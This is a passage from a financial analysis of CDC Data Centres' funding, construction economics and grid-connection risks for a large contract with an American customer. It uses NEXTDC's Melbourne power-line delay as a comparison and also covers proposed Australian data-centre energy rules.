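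CDC (2026) also mentions only strengths in its statement on the rating. Moody's analysts planned to use the webinar to discuss CDC's weaknesses and possible reasons for a downgrade, but neither Infratil nor CDC has reported any debt limit that would trigger one. The most likely cause of a downgrade is debt that keeps growing while earnings arrive late. CDC's net debt in March was almost 13 times its FY26 EBITDAF, which is very high for an investment-grade company. Moody's presumably accepted this because signed contracts should raise earnings quickly. A long delay to several buildings, the loss of a large tenant, or a decision to start many more buildings without customers would undermine that reasoning.

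A two-step downgrade would make CDC's debt speculative grade just as the company needed to borrow billions more. In November, Infratil still gave the rating as Baa2.

### Bonds and hybrids since May

CDC has used the rating to borrow from bond investors as well as banks. Its first new issue was A$1 billion of hybrid debt, which it announced on 25 May.

Hybrid debt combines features of a bond and a share. It pays interest, but if the company fails, hybrid investors are repaid after ordinary lenders and before shareholders. Hybrids usually last for decades, and the company can normally postpone interest payments without defaulting. Investors want a higher return for these risks, but rating agencies often count part of a hybrid as equity, so it weakens the company's credit rating less than ordinary debt would.

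Infratil's own hybrid, which it calls capital bonds, is an example. Infratil (2026) expected S&P to rate the bonds BBB-, two steps below Infratil itself, and to treat half their value as equity. If Moody's treats CDC's hybrid the same way, A$500 million of it would count as equity, the same amount that the shareholders put in three months earlier.

| Debt | Amount | Term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
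| Hybrid, May 2026 | A$1bn | – | 2.5 percentage points above the market benchmark |
| Senior bond, July 2026 | A$400m | 6 years | 1.45 points above, or about 6.1% a year |
| Senior bond, July 2026 | A$300m | 10 years | 1.75 points above, or about 6.6% a year |
| US private placement, launched mid-2026 | US$400m (about A$550m) | 10, 12 and 15 years | – |

The senior bonds rank ahead of the hybrid if CDC fails to pay. Allens (2026), the law firm that advised CDC, says the senior bonds were the first that a data centre operator had sold in Australia's medium-term note market, and that the hybrid was the first rated one of its kind there.

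Infratil reports that investors ordered almost six times the amount of the hybrid on sale and more than A$4 billion of the senior bonds, so CDC raised the bond sale from A$500 million to A$700 million. Even so, the new senior bonds cost slightly more than the 6% or so that CDC paid on its debt in FY26. The hybrid probably costs a little over 7%, which is still much cheaper than equity, because CDC's valuer assumes that shareholders want a return of more than 12%.

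A private placement is a sale of debt directly to a small group of investors, often insurance companies. In August Infratil expected the American placement to close that month and the money to arrive in the last quarter of 2026. The longest notes would mature in about 2041, after the American customer's minimum term ends. Their buyers would be relying on CDC to keep its buildings full between those dates.

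### What 555 MW costs to build

CDC's construction costs average in the "mid-teens" of millions of Australian dollars per megawatt, excluding land. Boyes said on the May results call that this figure is per megawatt of ICT capacity, the same measure the contract uses. Multiplying it by the larger "built" figures would overstate the cost by about 40%.

At A$15 million per megawatt, the contract's capacity would cost:

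555 MW × A$15 million = A$8.3 billion

The return on cost is the yearly earnings divided by the cost of construction:

A$1.0 billion ÷ A$8.3 billion = 12%

Neither number is exact. The table shows the return if CDC earns or spends somewhat more or less:

| Cost per MW | Total cost | Earning A$0.9bn a year | Earning A$1.0bn a year | Earning A$1.1bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$14m | A$7.8bn | 11.6% | 12.9% | 14.2% |
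| A$15m | A$8.3bn | 10.8% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| A$16m | A$8.9bn | 10.1% | 11.3% | 12.4% |

The cost could be lower than this, since CDC's average covers sites of different sizes and a large order for one customer should cost less per megawatt to build. The approved data centre on Glendenning Road in Sydney has an estimated cost of about A$9 million per megawatt of maximum demand, or about A$12 million per megawatt of computing if cooling and other systems add 30% to the load. But the developer's estimate may leave out equipment that CDC includes.

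Land and interest during construction, however, reduce the return. If CDC spent the A$8.3 billion evenly over two years and paid 6% interest, it would owe about A$0.5 billion in interest by the time the buildings opened. Adding that to the cost would cut the return to a little over 11%. CDC has not published a land cost for these campuses.

A 12% return on cost is consistent with Infratil's forecast of "mid-teens plus" returns on equity, because CDC funds part of the cost with debt at a lower interest rate. If CDC borrowed half the cost at 6.5%, it would pay about A$270 million a year in interest and have A$730 million left for shareholders. That is about 17.5% of the A$4.2 billion they would have put in, before tax. More debt would raise the return further but also increase the risk.

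### Who pays for the chips

The customer pays for the chips, servers and network equipment, so the A$8.3 billion does not include them. This equipment probably costs several times as much as the buildings. Anthropic's contract with Nscale in West Virginia, which appears to include computing, costs about US$16 million (A$23 million) a year per megawatt. The American customer's estimated annual rent to CDC is only A$2.2 million to A$2.7 million per megawatt.

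This arrangement protects CDC from the falling value of the chips, which lose value faster than anything else in a data centre and can be out of date within a few years. It also gives the customer a reason to stay while its equipment is still useful, because idle servers would cost it far more than the rent. By the end of the minimum term, however, the customer will probably have replaced the first chips and can decide where to put the next ones.

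### Does CDC need more equity?

When Infratil announced the contract, it said the deal was "within CDC's current growth plan" and did not require more money from shareholders. Comparing CDC's likely costs with the funding it has secured would test that claim.

At the end of March, CDC had 460 MW of leasable capacity in operation. It needs another 640 MW to supply the 1.1 GW that customers have now signed for, assuming all its existing capacity goes to those customers. At A$15 million per megawatt, that would cost A$9.6 billion. CDC had already spent about A$1.5 billion, or roughly a quarter of the cost of the 400 MW then under construction, which leaves about A$8.1 billion to spend by March 2029.

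| April 2026 to March 2029 | A$bn |
|---|---|
| Cash and undrawn bank loans at the start | 3.9 |
| Hybrid and senior bonds | 1.7 |
| US private placement, if completed | 0.6 |
| Earnings left after interest and tax (rough estimate) | 1.5 |
| **Total available** | **7.7** |
| **Needed for signed contracts, excluding land** | **8.1** |

CDC could close the gap of about A$0.4 billion with one more bond. Net debt would peak at around A$11.6 billion, a little over five times the A$2.2 billion a year that the contracts should earn, compared with almost 13 times earnings in March. Infratil's claim therefore looks right for the contract itself, provided that lenders keep lending and the buildings open roughly on time. The A$1 billion hybrid also helped by serving partly as equity.

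The claim doesn't cover everything CDC now wants to build. Finishing the extra 260 MW that no customer has signed for would cost about another A$3.9 billion. In July CDC also added 1.3 GW to its long-term plans, which would cost about A$20 billion at today's prices. Future rent could pay for some of this, but CDC would probably need new equity if it started much of it before the American contract was bringing in its full revenue.

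Infratil could probably provide its share. If CDC raised A$1 billion, Infratil would have to put in about A$500 million (NZ$600 million) to keep its stake at just under half. It had about NZ$1.4 billion of available liquidity in September and may sell another NZ$1 billion or more of assets, though it has also promised US$300 million to Longroad, its American renewable energy company.

### The main financial risks

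#### Cost overruns

If construction costs 10% more than expected, CDC would have to find another A$0.8 billion, and its return on cost would fall from 12% to about 11%. A 20% overrun would reduce the return to 10%. CDC would bear the whole increase if the rent is already fixed, but some landlords negotiate a rent that rises with the final cost. Infratil has not said which kind of rent CDC agreed, or whether CDC's builders have agreed to fixed prices.

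CDC says it builds in stages, repeats a standard design and has worked with its suppliers before. That experience should help, but CDC has never built this much at once, and other developers are competing for the same electricians and equipment. In November, Quartr reported that Infratil had raised its forecast for its share of capital spending across all its companies to between NZ$4.15 billion and NZ$4.45 billion. The increase could come from faster construction, higher costs or businesses other than CDC.

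#### Interest rates

Each extra percentage point of interest on A$8.3 billion would cost CDC A$83 million a year, or about 8% of the contract's estimated earnings. The cost would be about A$116 million on CDC's estimated peak debt of A$11.6 billion. Fixed-rate debt delays the effect until CDC refinances. The 6-year bonds come due in 2032, several years before the customer's minimum term ends.

Infratil points to the Baa2 rating and CDC's wider choice of lenders. Both should keep CDC's borrowing margin down, but they can't protect it from a rise in market rates. CDC's September valuation slipped because market rates rose. It isn't clear how much of CDC's debt has a fixed rate. A$650 million of the hybrid has a floating rate, though CDC may have used swaps to fix the cost.

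#### Reliance on one customer

The American customer accounts for an estimated 45% of CDC's future earnings. Without it, CDC would earn about A$1.2 billion a year once the other contracts were running. At 6.5%, interest on A$11.6 billion of debt would take about A$750 million of that. CDC could still pay the interest, but it would have little left to repay the principal and would probably lose its Baa2 rating.

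Infratil cites the customer's "high-end investment grade" credit and strong demand from other companies as reassurance. The customer's credit makes a failure to pay unlikely, but the demand from other companies is less reassuring. A large company would be most likely to give up space when demand for AI computing had fallen, and CDC would then be looking for tenants in a weak market.

#### Buildings that outlast the commitment

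If CDC borrowed the whole A$8.3 billion at 6.5% and spent all of the contract's A$1.0 billion a year on interest and repayments, it would still owe about A$2.1 billion after 10 years, a quarter of the original cost. If the rent started lower and rose by 3% a year, it would owe about A$2.4 billion. These figures leave out tax and land, so the actual balance would be higher.

Lenders would still be fairly safe at that point. Interest on A$2.1 billion would be about A$140 million a year, which a new tenant could cover even at a much lower rent. Shareholders would have more to lose, because in this example they would have received nothing for 10 years and would depend on what the buildings earned next.

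CDC and Infratil emphasise the renewal options and the chance to fit more computing into the same buildings as chips improve. A building with a large grid connection and liquid cooling should still be useful in the late 2030s. But CDC says in its presentation that adding denser equipment depends on spare power and infrastructure, so CDC may have to spend more on upgrades before the customer, or a new one, will sign for another 10 years.

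## Building the sites and connecting them to the grid

By the end of June 2026, CDC had started enough buildings to supply the whole 555 MW contract, most of them in western Sydney. Infratil says that CDC's power supply is on schedule, but it has published little that would let an outsider check this. Power delays have affected CDC's rival NEXTDC, which cut its profit forecast by more than a third in October because local opposition had halted work on a power line in Melbourne.

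### From an empty site to a paying tenant

CDC has to complete eight steps before it can bill a customer for new space. Some of the steps can overlap. For example, a builder can put up walls while the network company is still working on the power line. The times below are rough guides for a large Australian site.

| Step | Who decides | Rough time | What a delay looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
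| Land | CDC and the seller | Months, often long before construction | Usually nothing |
| Planning approval | The state government, for most large sites | 6 to 18 months | The application stays undecided on a public register |
| Grid connection agreement | The network company | 1 to 2 years | The developer stops giving a date for power |
| Substation and lines | The network company, with council consent for work on local roads | 2 to 3 years | Crews stop work along the route |
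| Building | CDC and its builder | 12 to 18 months | Little visible progress on the site |
| Fit-out | CDC and its equipment suppliers | 6 to 12 months, partly during construction | A finished shell without generators or cooling units |
| Testing | CDC, its builder and the customer | 2 to 4 months | A finished building that CDC doesn't count as operating |
| Customer move-in | The customer | Months, sometimes more than a year | Operating capacity rises but invoiced capacity doesn't |

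Elections can delay planning approval even on a state's fast track. In February 2026, NEXTDC applied to expand its M3 Melbourne campus under Victoria's Development Facilitation Program, which is open to eligible data centres (NEXTDC, *M3 Melbourne Power Delay and Revised FY27 Guidance*, 2026). The company doesn't expect an answer until 2027, because the state held an election on 28 November and governments avoid major decisions during a campaign. New South Wales votes in March 2027, and any CDC application still waiting there could face a similar pause. CDC's cooling system may help with other approvals. Infratil (2025) reported that low water use was speeding up consents for new CDC sites where water is limited.

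The connection agreement sets how much power a site may draw, from what date, and who pays for the equipment. Before signing, the network company studies whether its lines and transformers can carry the extra load. It often supplies a large site in stages, so a campus may have enough power for its first building but not for its third. CDC pays for substations at its large campuses, which gives it some control over the schedule, but it has much less control over lines outside the campus or transformers further up the network.

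A late grid connection can also delay testing. Before a customer moves in, engineers connect large electric heaters to imitate the servers, then cut the grid supply to check that the backup generators take over. They can run some tests on generators alone, but they need the permanent grid connection to test the whole system.

### Which campuses could hold 555 MW

Infratil's pipeline tables point to Marsden Park in western Sydney as the main site, though neither company has confirmed it. Infratil reported that CDC started about 500 MW of new capacity between April and June 2026, the quarter in which it signed the American contract, and that the new buildings were at Marsden Park and at Laverton in Melbourne. The state figures give a rough split between the two:

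| Leasable MW | Under construction, March | Opened by June | Started by June (calculated) | Under construction, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 220 | 70 | 410 | 560 |
| Victoria | 150 | 0 | 80 | 230 |

CDC also had about 20 MW under construction elsewhere in Australia. The 70 MW that opened in New South Wales was at Eastern Creek, CDC's older Sydney campus. That leaves about 150 MW that CDC had started in the state before April. Some of it could be at Marsden Park too, because Infratil's *Update on CDC Customer Contracts and December Independent Valuation* said in early 2025 that construction of the first stage there would begin within six months.

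The American customer could take up most of the 810 MW under construction. By September CDC's other customers had signed for about 545 MW, close to the 550 MW already operating. If they all fitted into the operating buildings, the American contract would leave about 255 MW of the new capacity to spare. In practice they won't fit that neatly. For example, about 80 MW of the operating capacity is in New Zealand, and Infratil said that the AI company Firmus would take about 40 MW in Melbourne.

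The buildings now under construction in Melbourne are too small to hold the whole 555 MW contract. Those in Sydney could just hold it, since they total 560 MW and "campuses" could mean Eastern Creek and Marsden Park. CDC is more likely to split the contract between the two cities. If it does so in proportion to all the capacity under construction in each state, about 390 MW would be in Sydney and 165 MW in Melbourne. If it counts only the buildings started after March, Sydney's share rises to about 465 MW. In both cases, a delay at Marsden Park would matter far more than one at Laverton.

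Eastern Creek probably accounts for a smaller part of the contract. CDC may still have unfinished buildings there, and these could open before the new ones at Marsden Park.

### Whether CDC is building fast enough

CDC started building at Laverton in February 2025, and Infratil says the first building began operating in October 2026, about 20 months later. That building is probably for other customers, because the American customer's capacity isn't due until April 2027 or later.

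If the buildings that CDC started between April and June 2026 take 20 months, as Laverton did, they will open between December 2027 and February 2028. The last of the contracted capacity is due by March 2029, which leaves CDC about a year to spare. The first deadline is tighter, because the American customer is due to take an estimated 155 to 200 MW by March 2028, and a building that opens in February would only just meet it. The first capacity therefore probably has to come from the 150 MW in New South Wales that CDC had started earlier. Laverton is only one example, and larger buildings could take longer.

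CDC's recent construction record is good. At the end of 2024, it had 302 MW of built capacity operating and 388 MW under construction, a total of 690 MW. Fifteen months later, 671 MW was operating. CDC had opened everything that was under construction in Canberra and Auckland, and about 25 MW more than was under construction in Melbourne. In Sydney, it was about 45 MW short, probably because of two data centres at Eastern Creek that Infratil described as "nearing operational status" in March. Infratil hadn't promised to open all of this capacity by then, so the shortfall doesn't prove that CDC was late.

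Over those 15 months CDC opened roughly 17 MW of leasable capacity a month. To supply all 1.1 GW of its contracts by March 2029, it has to open about 18 MW a month from October 2026. That average is therefore achievable, but much of the capacity is due late in the period. CDC expects to start billing for another 400 MW in FY29 alone, or about 33 MW a month, which is twice its recent pace.

CDC had 810 MW of capacity under construction in both June and September, so Infratil's figures show no net progress in that quarter. That alone isn't worrying, because Infratil counts a building as under construction until it reaches the customer's service milestones, whether it is half-built or has only its foundations. The Laverton building should appear as operating capacity in the December figures.

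Infratil's longer-term pipeline has grown much faster. Telecompaper's *CDC valuation broadly flat at AUD 18.45 bn* gives 4.2 GW for the end of September, about 60% more than the 2.6 GW for March, presumably measured on the same basis. Infratil published a figure of 2.9 GW in May, but that was in built megawatts. Most of the increase came from the 1.3 GW of future sites that CDC added by June. The other 0.3 GW or so may be a 250 MW project at Stratford in New Zealand that CDC is exploring with the power company Contact Energy, but that is a guess based on its size.

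CDC doesn't need any of this growth to fulfil the American contract. Infratil's "future build" category ranges from late-stage projects on secured land to early plans, and CDC may change the projects' locations. The category shows how much CDC hopes to sell later, but it doesn't help in judging whether CDC can deliver 555 MW by 2029.

### How a power line held up NEXTDC

NEXTDC has had difficulty expanding its M3 campus in West Footscray, in Melbourne's inner west, which was already partly operating. The local electricity distributor, Jemena, has to upgrade its 66-kilovolt lines before it can supply more power. Radar Digital's *NextDC reduces revenue forecast by A$ 140 million after electrical delay* (2026) reports that residents objected to 15-metre poles. The Queenslander's *Data centre developer's shares plunge after backlash* (2026) says the dispute is over very large power lines through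 a suburban neighbourhood.

Jemena suspended parts of the work in September 2026 and told NEXTDC that it didn't expect to resume before February 2027. It cited safety concerns and said its crews couldn't access the work sites. The council, which controls the local roads, was also withholding its consent while consultation continued.

NEXTDC now expects the extra power between July 2027 and June 2028 (its FY28, which ends three months after CDC's). Later increases depend on new transformers at Brooklyn Terminal Station, a large substation on the high-voltage network. NEXTDC expects the first of these transformer projects to finish late too.

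| NEXTDC's forecast for the year to June 2027 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | A$615m–640m | A$475m–500m |
| Underlying EBITDA | A$385m–410m | A$245m–265m |
| Capital spending | A$5.25bn–5.75bn | A$4.5bn–5.0bn |

The affected contracts accounted for about A$140 million of both revenue and EBITDA in the August forecast. Forecast EBITDA fell by as much as revenue because NEXTDC expected almost no savings in running costs. The October forecast may be too low, since NEXTDC removed all the income from those contracts, including income from some capacity it was already billing for. On 20 November it raised the lower ends of its forecast ranges to A$485 million for revenue and A$260 million for EBITDA, according to Telecompaper's *NextDC raises FY27 earnings guidance following capex review*. The increase came partly from stronger sales outside M3.

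Investors reacted much more strongly than A$140 million of missing revenue would justify. NEXTDC's shares fell 42% (Ganglani, 2026, *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*). *Australia's AI build-out hits the grid* (Gao, 2026) puts the drop in market value at A$3 billion, more than 20 times the missing revenue. Investors were probably also worried about the late transformers, the undecided planning application and the chance of similar opposition elsewhere.

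NEXTDC paused projects that had no customer contract, and Ganglani reports that it also stopped buying land. It is still building the data halls at M3. In November the company said it would avoid sites near homes and consult residents earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026).

This matters for CDC because M3 appeared to have the same strengths as CDC's projects. Gao writes that a hyperscale customer had already signed for the capacity, and NEXTDC had about A$8.7 billion of cash and undrawn loans. Neither the signed contract nor the funding was enough to get the poles installed. NEXTDC says that the capacity remains under contract "subject to the customer's rights", and it mentions possible service credits, which usually reduce a customer's bill when a supplier falls short.

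A comparable delay would cost CDC a similar amount. If the American customer's first 155 to 200 MW, which should open gradually over FY28, arrived six months late, CDC would lose about A$115 million to A$150 million of EBITDAF that year, assuming annual earnings of A$2 million per MW. That would be 12% to 15% of its A$1 billion forecast, a smaller share than the 36% NEXTDC lost, because CDC's other customers would be paying for much more capacity by then.

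### Infratil's reply

NEXTDC's announcement appears to have worried Infratil's shareholders. In a notice titled *Australian data centre update*, Infratil said it had received "a number of investor queries" about when sites under construction would get power, and that CDC had confirmed its delivery was "robust". On 18 November, Infratil added that construction timelines and power delivery were "tracking to plan".

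This assurance is useful evidence, since Infratil would be in serious trouble with the stock exchanges if it knew the assurance was false. But CDC's plan isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with actual progress. Such assurances can also become outdated quickly. NEXTDC was still counting on the M3 revenue in August, a month before Jemena stopped work.

Infratil says CDC chooses industrial areas with access to high-voltage infrastructure. This should help, because a short line past warehouses and factories will attract fewer objections than a long one past houses. However, the dispute at M3 was over the line's route, and a campus in an industrial area may still need a line that runs through a suburb. The opening at Laverton is stronger evidence, because it shows CDC got at least some new power in western Melbourne while Jemena's work was stalled. It doesn't show that the supply is large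 enough for the later buildings.

Jemena's dispute shouldn't directly affect CDC's sites at Marsden Park, Eastern Creek and Laverton, because Endeavour Energy runs the local network around the first two and Powercor runs the one around Laverton. The transformers at Brooklyn Terminal Station are a more plausible shared problem. CDC's first Melbourne campus is in Brooklyn, and Infratil has not said which terminal station supplies it or Laverton. If either campus needs the same new transformers as M3, CDC could have to wait for them too.

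Infratil could answer most of these doubts by publishing a few facts about Marsden Park and Laverton:

- how much power each connection agreement guarantees, and from what date
- which lines and substations the network companies still have to finish
- whether those lines pass homes, and whether the councils have given consent
- how much of the capacity depends on upgrades further up the network

Network companies' yearly planning reports list major upgrades and their expected dates, and may give an early warning if a date slips from one report to the next. Infratil's own figures will show a problem later. CDC expects to be invoicing about 620 MW by March 2028, so if its operating capacity is still below that level at the end of 2027, the American contract is probably running late.

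### New rules on power, water and location

The federal government plans to set conditions for large data centres that could apply to CDC's new buildings. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate a national AI Standard with minimum requirements for energy, water and location. According to Infratil's August newsletter, the plan includes requirements for new renewable generation and firm capacity.

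Energy ministers were due to consider changes to the National Electricity Rules in September. They also wanted data centres to show "demand flexibility", or using less grid power when supply is short. CDC can switch to batteries or generators for a time, but only its American customer can decide to slow down the computers, so CDC would need the customer's agreement if the final rules require slowing them.

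The rules were apparently still unsettled in November, when Project Ares in the Northern Territory was waiting for them. It isn't clear whether they will cover buildings already under construction. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the electricity rules, advised that the government could introduce the changes in stages and adjust them to a site's size and effect on the grid. If the changes are staged, they might not apply to the first buildings in 2027. But most of the American customer's capacity is due after March 2028, and sites this large would be among the least likely to get less strict requirements.

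To comply fully, CDC or its customer would need the output of about 1.5 GW of new wind farms once the contract reaches its likely mature use of about 4.7 TWh a year. This assumes the farms produce 35% of their maximum over the year. A wind farm can take longer to plan and build than a data centre, but the load would take years to reach 4.7 TWh a year. The government has signalled that companies could comply by signing long-term purchase agreements with new projects or by investing in them directly, and a hyperscaler could probably do either.

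Infratil says that CDC is "well placed" to meet the new requirements and could draw on Infratil's experience in renewable energy. This is easy to believe for water, because CDC's cooling loops use so little. CDC's preference for industrial land should also help with the location rules. It is less clear how well placed CDC is to handle the extra cost of electricity, because Infratil hasn't said whether CDC can pass it on under the American contract.

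States can add conditions when they approve a project. The energy ministers said the national plan builds on "work already underway in some jurisdictions", so the federal rules may not replace what states require. New planning conditions usually apply to new applications, so buildings that already have approval would be exempt. CDC presumably has approval for most of the capacity it is building for this contract, since it has started work. But planning approval for a campus doesn't always cover the power lines that supply it, and a council can still refuse to let crews dig up a road.
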